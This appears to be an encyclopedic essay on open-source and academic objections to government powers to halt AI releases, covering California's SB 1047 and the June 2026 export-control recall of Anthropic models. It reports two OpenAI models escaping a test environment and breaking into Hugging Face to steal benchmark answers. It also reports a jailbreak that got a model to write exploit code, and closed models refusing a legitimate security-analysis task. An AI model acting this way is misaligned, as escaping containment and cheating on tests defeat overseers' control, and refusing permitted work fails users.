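# Open-source and academic-freedom arguments against government powers to halt AI releases and research

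## What halt powers are and who objects to them in the name of openness

Halt powers are legal authorities that let a government block the release of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, withdraw a model already in use, or suspend the training and research behind one. Campaigners and legislators have proposed them since 2023, and in June 2026 the United States used one to force two models made by Anthropic off the market for several weeks. Many objectors appeal to openness. They argue that science and software advance when anyone can inspect earlier work and build on it, and that a government able to halt AI will in practice harm the open part of the field most. Their opponents reply that when anyone can copy a dangerous model, a government must act early or not at all. Much of the disagreement depends on what a government halts and whose work it is.

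### Weights, and who holds them

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's predictions fit the training data. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which the chipmaker Nvidia released in June 2026, has 550 billion weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and the necessary hardware can run the model, train it further for a new purpose (fine-tuning), or undo the training that made it refuse harmful requests.

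A closed model stays on its developer's or a partner's servers, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but strictly, the term also requires the code and information about the training data. The Open Source Initiative, in *Openness Made All of This Possible* (2026), defines an open-source AI system by the freedom to use, study, modify and share it. Most downloadable models do not meet this definition. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and without the training code, so Bengio and colleagues class them as open-weight only.

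Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but anyone who kept the file can post it elsewhere. The host of a closed model, by contrast, can repair or withdraw it for every user at once. How much this difference matters for a given release depends on its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a near-equivalent has already been widely downloaded, blocking one more model prevents little harm. Bengio and colleagues consider marginal risk a useful test, but note that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, can add up to a large increase that nobody decided to accept.

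### Four ways to halt a model

The most familiar halt power is the power to refuse or delay a release. Under a release-approval rule, a developer may not release a model until a public authority agrees. OpenAI faced something close to this in June 2026. Officials judged that its GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those behind the restrictions on Anthropic, and the company delayed the full rollout and split it into restricted tiers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. For a company that hosts its model, such a delay means weeks of waiting and lost revenue, but it can serve some customers while others wait. A company that publishes weights has fewer options. It can show the model to auditors or offer it through an app first, but publication itself is all or nothing, so an official with doubts has to refuse. A university group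 that wants to post a fine-tuned public model beside its paper would need either an exemption or someone to handle the application.

A recall is an order to withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to comply with export controls and restored access some weeks later. It could do this because the models had never left servers that it or its partners controlled. If the models had been open-weight, the same order could have closed the official download page but would have had little effect on copies already downloaded. University researchers whose experiments run on a company's servers lose access to the model partway through a study if it is recalled, while those working from downloaded weights still have their copy, though it may no longer be lawful to use.

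A recall works on closed models but hardly at all on open ones, so a government that wants the same control over both has to act on open models before release. Developers of open models see this as a rule written against them, and they objected loudly on those grounds in 2024 to SB 1047, a California bill with a shutdown requirement.

A pause on training applies earlier, before a model exists. Such rules usually target frontier models, the most capable of their time, and identify them by a compute threshold. This is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which the rule applies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines a ban on large-scale training with inspections of the medium-scale training that it would still allow. Under this kind of ban, a company that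 hosts its model can keep selling the current version, and outsiders can keep sharing and improving the weights that an open developer has already released. The ban would barely affect a university group, which cannot afford training runs of that size.

It would notice a limit on what it may study or publish. The same draft treaty restricts research that contributes to frontier AI, reasoning that better algorithms would otherwise let capabilities grow without larger training runs. It also restricts research that could help developers evade inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a workshop paper on how to police such an agreement, gives the example of decentralised training methods, which spread one training run across many scattered computers. If a rule forbade only publishing such a method, a closed company that found one could still use it internally, and might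 well have kept it secret anyway. An open developer could not release its code, and a doctoral student could not publish the work as a thesis chapter.

Export law can have much the same effect as a power to halt releases. The law firm Steptoe (2026) lists in its legislative tracker a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 to prohibit, among other things, the export of AI technologies to China. Such a ban could restrict open releases, because posting something for the whole world also makes it available to China. Critics also expect a chilling effect where a rule's boundary is vague, as it still is in the draft treaty's research provisions, because people give up lawful work when they fear that the rule might be applied to them.

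### Who objects, and what they stand to gain

Open-source organisations such as the Open Source Initiative, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation have the clearest motive, because they exist to defend shared code. They can also point out that closed laboratories use open-source software to train their models. Academics want models that they can take apart without a company's permission and that will still be available when someone tries to replicate their results. Both groups have ties to industry (the Linux Foundation maintains the licence under which Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra), but they had a stake in openness before the AI boom.

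The commercial objectors have more immediate reasons. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, and the largest closed developers are designing their own chips to depend on it less. Open-weight models spread demand to company data centres and regional cloud firms, which, as Tom's Hardware observed, have no in-house chips to use instead. Start-ups that build on other companies' models want those models to be cheap and adjustable. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" on the market. Venture funds such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator hold shares in many start-ups that want the same thing. Forlini concluded that everyone weighing in against a ban had a business interest in preventing it, whatever genuine concerns they also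 had.

The developers of closed models also have a financial stake. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in the summer of 2026, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that plentiful open models could reduce their profit margins. The Open Source Initiative goes further and accuses "incumbents" of advocating restrictions that would let them set prices. That accusation is too sweeping for Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban on open-weight models, though he disputes the security case for them.

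### From the pause letter to the summer of 2026

The modern argument dates from the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signers did not ask for any limit on downloadable models, though they did ask for systems to track leaked ones. They also stressed that they did not want a pause on AI development in general. Fortune (2023) reported in July that BCS, the British chartered institute for IT, had called the demand unrealistic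 and said that it helped bad actors.

Openness became a cause of its own that October, with Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Its 1,821 signers included Yann LeCun, then at Meta, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, Stella Biderman of the open research group EleutherAI, the head of the French model developer Mistral and an investor from Andreessen Horowitz. Academics were therefore on both sides from the start. The signers granted that people can abuse open models but said the same is true of proprietary ones, and they argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They warned that the wrong kind of regulation, adopted in haste, could concentrate power. "Openness is an antidote, not a poison", they wrote, though they acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models. The statement defended openness in general, so a person could sign it and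 still accept some halt powers.

Both sides then hardened their positions. In March 2024, while the US Commerce Department was collecting public comments on open models, Mozilla (2024) published a joint letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, urging "great caution" over any regulation of their publication. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, on the other side, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

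A Chinese model brought the open-weights camp together in 2026. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which anyone could download and which rivalled the best American systems. Within days the press reported that the Trump administration was weighing trade block-lists, security warnings and a possible executive order against such models. On 24 July Nvidia published the camp's reply, an open letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft had organised the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

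The signers argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying frontier prices. They say open weights also keep a few firms from controlling the technology and spare customers from depending on one supplier. On security, they argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, whereas many independent researchers can probe an open model and help repair it. The signers concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They ask Washington to expand access to computing power, fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, which American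 officials had accused Moonshot of using to copy a US model.

The letter offers little evidence for a document about policy. It cites no studies and relies heavily on an analogy with open-source software that only partly fits. A programmer can read source code line by line, while someone with only a model's weights can test how it behaves but cannot see what data shaped it. The signers also do not define "premature". They reject prohibition but do not make clear whether they would accept a short delay for testing, a much smaller request.

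The letter's first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Perplexity and Andreessen Horowitz (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*), as well as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Tom's Hardware noted that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. Axios reported that Google and OpenAI, whose models are mostly closed, had joined by the following Monday, so support for the letter was not simply a matter of business models. OpenAI had its own reason to dislike federal control over releases, having just been through the delay of GPT-5.6. By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a copy of the letter with an updated list, carried more than 270 names, including Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX. Anthropic was not on the list, and neither was any university, although the letter names universities among those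 who would benefit. The 2023 statement is therefore a better source for the academic case.

Four days after the open-weights letter, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that development, but did not call for a slowdown now. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day, a little under half from Anthropic, whose chief executive was among the signers. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed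 the statement as companies. These companies, too, had a commercial reason to want common rules, because a laboratory that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, according to experts cited by Nolan.

Both camps cited an incident that OpenAI had disclosed that month, in which two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open models, to steal the answers to a benchmark. Those who wanted a brake said it showed how weak the laboratories' control already was. Open-weights advocates pointed out that Hugging Face had turned to open models it could run itself to analyse the attack logs, after commercial closed models refused the task on security grounds, as Axios reported.

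OpenAI signed both letters, which are consistent in principle because one is about who may hold a model's weights and the other is about how fast companies build the next model. They would conflict when a slowdown had to be enforced, because making it verifiable may require limits on research methods and on the release of frontier weights. The objections made in the name of openness would then apply in full. They come down to three claims.

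Halt powers would lead researchers and developers to publish less, including work that no rule forbids.

They would concentrate advanced AI in a few closed companies, because those companies can absorb delays and paperwork that smaller and open developers cannot.

They would weaken independent safety research by taking away the models that outsiders can study without a company's permission.

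## Can a published model be shut down? The dispute over California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February. Both houses had approved it by 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The final version applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of that computation, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

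SB 1047 would have given California an indirect power to halt AI models through the courts. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure its weights, write a safety protocol and "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill did not require approval for releases, and developers would have stated in their own protocols when they would use that capability. But the state's attorney general could have sued over a violation and asked a court for an injunction. In the June draft, the remedies included a court-ordered shutdown and deletion of the weights.

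### The shutdown clause as a ban on open weights

Opponents from the open-source side argued that the bill effectively banned open-weight models at the frontier, although it contained no explicit ban. The bill required the developer of a covered model to be able to shut it down, and they took this to mean stopping every copy. Once the weights are public, copies run on machines that the developer cannot reach and may not know about. On this reading, a developer who published a covered model's weights would break the law, so the only legal way to offer such a model was to keep it closed.

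The debate was over whether the bill's definition of a shutdown included released copies of a model, and legislators rewrote that definition several times. Nobody seriously disputed that such copies are beyond the developer's control. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed for Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, called it "essentially impossible" for open developers to track changes to their code and ensure that an off switch works.

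| Version (2024) | What a "full shutdown" had to stop | Effect on published weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | A covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" | Read literally, the duty reached every copy anywhere |
| 5 June | The same, but only on computers held by the original developer or the operator of a large computing cluster; access under a standard licence, with no individual negotiation, did not count | Most openly licensed copies fell outside the duty |
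| 20 June | Training, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer" | Unclear |
| Final, August | Training, "a covered model controlled by a developer", and derivatives that the developer controls | Copies outside the developer's control fell outside the duty |

The objection was sound in April, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "person" as any individual, company or non-governmental group, so the shutdown requirement covered even a copy on a stranger's laptop. A developer could avoid this requirement by certifying that a model would have no hazardous capability, but had to make that judgement before training, when there was no model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22. In June the committee removed the exemption, so every covered model needed a shutdown capability, even if it turned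 out to be harmless.

The committee rewrote the shutdown clause at the same time. Its analysts wanted to let developers build the switch into the hardware that runs a model instead of the model itself, and they assured the open-source community that it could "rest easy". But their new wording carelessly attached the phrase "controlled by a developer" to derivatives and left "a covered model" unqualified. Since the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, a lawyer could have argued that a downloaded copy was exempt as a derivative outside the developer's control, or included as a covered model.

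The best-known attack on the clause was an opinion piece by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, published in Fortune on 6 August, while the bill still had that wording. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that developers will hesitate to build on programs they download if they fear those programs "will be deleted". A day later Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, similarly wrote in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that no entrepreneur would build a product on an AI system whose developer could "pull the plug at any time".

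This complaint is hard to reconcile with the argument that shutdown is impossible, because a developer that cannot reach a downloaded copy cannot delete it either. Li and Lofgren's fear makes sense only if developers would respond to the law by building some remote control into the weights they publish, and the June amendments were meant to make that unnecessary. Their description does fit closed models, whose developers can always withdraw access, yet entrepreneurs regularly build on those.

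Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, told Lofgren the bill was "clear" that a developer had to be able to shut down a model only while it possessed the model. *Dear Fei-Fei*, by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported the bill, gave Li much the same answer, based on his understanding of the latest version. Both men described the bill's intention correctly, but its text was not yet clear. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which mostly faults the bill's opponents, gives the fairest verdict. It treats the accuracy of Li's claim as "more ambiguous" than that of other criticisms because of the unqualified phrase. The article is less reliable on the earlier drafts, which it describes as unambiguously limited to models under the developer's control, although the April text had no such limit.

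The August amendment added the words "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model". Under the amended text, a developer that published its weights had to be able to stop only its own training runs and the copies it ran itself. The argument that the shutdown duty amounted to a ban on open weights no longer applied to the bill that reached the governor.

One shutdown requirement could still have affected some users of open models. Operators of large computing clusters had to be able to cut off any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, including any machines running that customer's existing models. A company working with downloaded weights at that scale could have lost its rented hardware, but a university group would almost never have rented that much computing power.

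### Answering for other people's versions

The second argument against the bill was that users could modify downloaded weights in ways that make a safe model dangerous. If the law holds the original developer responsible for the result, a prudent developer will not publish the weights, even without a shutdown duty. This objection was harder to resolve by changing a definition, because it depends on how much responsibility the law assigns and how companies react.

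Jeremy Howard, chief executive of the research company Answer.AI, made the broadest version of the argument in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a personal submission on an early draft. He argued that the creator of a general-purpose tool, like the developer of a web browser, cannot prevent all harmful uses of it, so only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would dare to make such a tool. Howard wanted the state to regulate uses of AI in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice instead. Li likewise argued that developers, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", could not predict every possible use of their models. Lofgren expected companies to respond by no longer releasing open models. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, objected more bluntly and in less detail, telling Fortune (2024) in July that there were "sensible proposals"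 for regulating AI but that SB 1047 was not one of them.

The comparison with a web browser exaggerates what the bill required. The bill covered only "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which amounts to a limited marginal-risk test. Developers did not have to foresee every use. As Brookings pointed out, the earlier standard of "reasonable assurance" expressly did not mean certainty, and the final one, "reasonable care", has centuries of case law behind it. Small developers had no duties unless they spent the sums in the bill's definition, which Andreessen Horowitz overlooked when it claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning at any cost.

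A large company that wanted to publish a covered model had better grounds for concern. Under the June draft, somebody who fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for it only after using 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation that defined a covered model. Until then, the original developer was responsible for the modified version. The committee's own analysts doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a range of modifications. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, while OpenAI's own guidance suggested that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens could begin to change a model's behaviour. On those figures, a stranger could alter a model using one 65-millionth as much data as its original training had used. According to Brookings, stripping the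 safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 took 45 minutes and less than $2.50.

In August legislators added a $10 million threshold. A person who fine-tuned a covered model would now become the developer of a new one only if they spent more than that sum and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. This gave firm protection to start-ups and universities that adapt other people's models, but its immediate effect was small. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, as the bill's main thresholds imply, then 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, so the new condition would have mattered only after computing prices had fallen by two thirds.

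The amendment helped the company that published the original weights less than it first appears to. In the version the California Legislature passed, a fine-tuned copy counted as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded the cheap modifications that worried the committee. But the developer still had to take reasonable care that the covered model itself did not "materially enable" a critical harm, and its testing had to address what others might later do to the model. It also had to take reasonable steps against "unsafe post-training modifications" of the covered model, and the bill did not clearly limit this duty to copies under the developer's control. If a stranger could make a model dangerous for a few dollars, its publisher would have had trouble showing that it had met these duties.

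The final bill would also have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm. The same rule applied to open and closed models, but it would have been harder to meet for a company that published its weights, because anyone could then remove the safeguards. A company that hosts its model can cite its filters, its monitoring and its ability to ban users as evidence that it has reduced the risk. At some level of capability, then, the law would have allowed a company to sell access to a model but not to publish it.

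This is the strongest objection to survive the amendments. A coalition letter on the R Street Institute's website stated it fairly accurately. The letter acknowledged that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. The letter assumes that future models will be dangerous enough to trigger the prohibition. If they are not, a developer that has tested its model with reasonable care may publish it.

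Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill, largely agreed about its effect. In a reply to Li that Wiener's office had helped to arrange, Bengio (2024) argued that the shutdown exception existed to make compliance possible for open developers, but that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He considered this difficulty a merit, since nobody can take back a released model, and wanted a democratic process to decide how much risk was acceptable. The bill left much of that decision to juries, who would have judged after the fact whether a developer had been careful enough.

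Brookings answered that developers already owe the public reasonable care under ordinary liability law, so the bill would have made open release harder only where it went beyond existing duties. That is right about liability, but the bill also added annual outside audits, a published protocol and enforcement by the attorney general, with civil penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation. Brookings understood the final amendments to let the attorney general sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, an overview for the Carnegie Endowment, applied that condition to civil penalties and listed injunctions separately. The bill's wording supports Kohler's reading, so the attorney general could have asked a court to block an open release before anyone had suffered harm, but would have had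 to persuade the court that the developer had broken the law.

### Academics on both sides

Li also predicted that the bill would "deal a death knell to academic AI". The bill would not have applied to universities directly, and Li acknowledged that academic models fell below its threshold, though she warned that better public funding could one day lift them above it. The harm would have come through the few companies that publish open-weight models. Students and researchers learn from these models but could never afford to train them, so they depend on the companies to keep publishing them.

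Many academics shared this worry. Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses, along with junior researchers from Stanford and the University of Southern California, signed a statement against the bill. They warned of chilling effects on open releases "to the detriment of research" and called the exceptions for open-weight models insufficient, according to CalChamber, the business lobby that led the industry opposition. Another 228 people signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill. The first three signatories are professors at the University of California, Berkeley. One of them, Joseph Gonzalez, wrote that the bill would "kill" open-source development of models needed for research, including safety research. Yann LeCun signed as a New York University professor. Company founders, executives and investors, including partners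 at Andreessen Horowitz, far outnumber the academics on the list.

The opponents had little evidence about how companies such as Meta would have behaved, and universities' supply of models depended on that. Lofgren cited Meta's decision not to release an advanced model in Europe, which she attributed to European rules. This is one case, under different laws, and Meta was campaigning against SB 1047. Lofgren also cited a July 2024 report in which the US telecommunications agency advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet. The report supports her view that the evidence of danger was thin, but it does not show how developers would have reacted to a duty of care. Li had a commercial interest too, since her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024).

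The organisations with the most practical experience of open models took a more conditional position. In a joint letter to Wiener on 8 August, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI expressed concern about the bill "as currently written" (Mozilla, 2024). They asked for a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance", a review of the testing duties for derivatives, regular updates to the threshold and a broader definition of open source. They also praised CalCompute, the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, and thanked Wiener's staff for their willingness to talk. They did not mention the shutdown clause, although it was still ambiguous at the time.

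The final amendments met some of these demands. "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", the state would have had to update the computing thresholds every year, and the $100 million minimum excluded models that cost less to train. The nine-member board that approved the updates would have included a member of the open-source community and two academics. Mozilla still warned of serious harm to open source after the bill passed, and the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta helped found, maintained its objections. Lemley thought that the changes had reduced the harm to open developers but that compliance would still be a significant burden. That judgement is reasonable for a developer able to spend $100 million on a training run, but it does not apply to the volunteers and students whom the campaign against the bill often invoked.

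The bill also had prominent academic supporters. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, wrote to the state's leaders on 7 August with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard. Lessig founded Creative Commons, which produces the best-known licences for sharing creative work, so supporting openness did not always mean opposing the bill. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and stressed that no company would need a licence or an agency's permission to train or release a model. They did not discuss open weights, so Bengio's reply to Li remained the main academic answer on that point.

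Whether a company's models were open or closed did not reliably predict its position on the bill either. Kohler lists Google and OpenAI as opponents along with Meta, while Anthropic gave measured support after the legislature adopted some of its amendments.

### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the legislature, he mentioned neither open source nor the shutdown clause. He objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size and cost instead of actual risk. Newsom (2024) argued that covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.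 He wrote that any future law should rest on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do.

Some of Newsom's reasoning matched the open-source camp's arguments. Howard, too, had asked the state to regulate uses, and Lofgren had called the science behind the bill immature. But Newsom's reasoning about model size ran against the interests of open developers, because the bill's high threshold kept start-ups, universities and most open projects outside it. A law covering small but dangerous models could have applied to many of them. In a statement from his office, Wiener complained that the governor faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he asked a group of researchers led by Li to help design new safeguards.

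Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it keeps the earlier bill's whistleblower protections and plan for CalCompute. It has no shutdown requirement and does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

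## The first recall: the US order against two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to take its two newest models offline worldwide. The department relied on export controls, which required no new law, and lifted them after 18 days. California's legislators had spent most of 2024 defining a shutdown power, but it never became law.

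Ten days before the letter, President Donald Trump had chosen a voluntary system. The Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave officials 60 days to design a framework for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before they shared a model with other "trusted partners", whom the two sides would select together. Under agreements that NIST (2026), the US standards agency, described in May, developers were already giving models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), often with safeguards reduced or removed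 so that it could test the models' capabilities.

The executive order stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise any mandatory licensing of new models. This limited only what officials could do under that section. A later clause preserved every power that agencies already had under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### From launch to withdrawal

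On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different protections. Fable 5, the public version, ran behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's protections (a "jailbreak"). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

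At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence for a named item or activity. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad.

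American citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept their access. But the letter took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. With a few weeks' notice, it might have been able to exclude only foreign users, though that would still have cut off most of the world.

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The exemption applied only to Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than the public version, therefore returned first, for organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, while the public version remained unavailable.

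Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick attached terms, writing in a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and deal with security problems proactively. Anthropic announced its own commitments, including earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests.

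Meanwhile, two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied on 26 June and opened the model to around 20 companies.

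Accounts differ on whether OpenAI or the government chose the partners in that arrangement. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which suggests that OpenAI chose them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, and Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, described approval customer by customer. If the press accounts are right, officials were deciding who could use a commercial product, although no law required OpenAI to ask them. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards a wider release and objected to making it the long-term default.

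### The government's reasons

Commerce never published a technical case for its letter, so the government's reasons come mostly from people speaking for it. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's reckless response to problems with the release had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort.

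Anthropic disputed almost all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

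Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was. The company reported on 30 June that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the security specialists who wrote to the government in mid-June also believed that other models could replicate the Amazon research. However, Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the identification of known flaws, and the company did not acknowledge the exploit code until two and a half weeks later. It is still unclear whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request to fix the problem, because neither side has published the exchange.

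Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic had insisted on exemptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). In August a federal judge ruled that this designation was unlawful and described it as retaliation against a critic (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). That ruling makes the suspicion more credible, but it concerned a different department and a different law. The request to OpenAI two weeks after the letter suggests that officials also had a general worry about models that are good at hacking, although they had given Anthropic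 an order rather than a request.

Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair process set out in statute, and repeated this in its statement on the evening of the recall. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power in an essay earlier that month, with outside assessments and protection against political favouritism. After the controls ended, the company asked for binding rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers. Such rules would also suit it commercially, because they would bind its rivals.

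### Remote access as an export

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which allowed lawyers to examine its legal basis. Commerce cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that allows it to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

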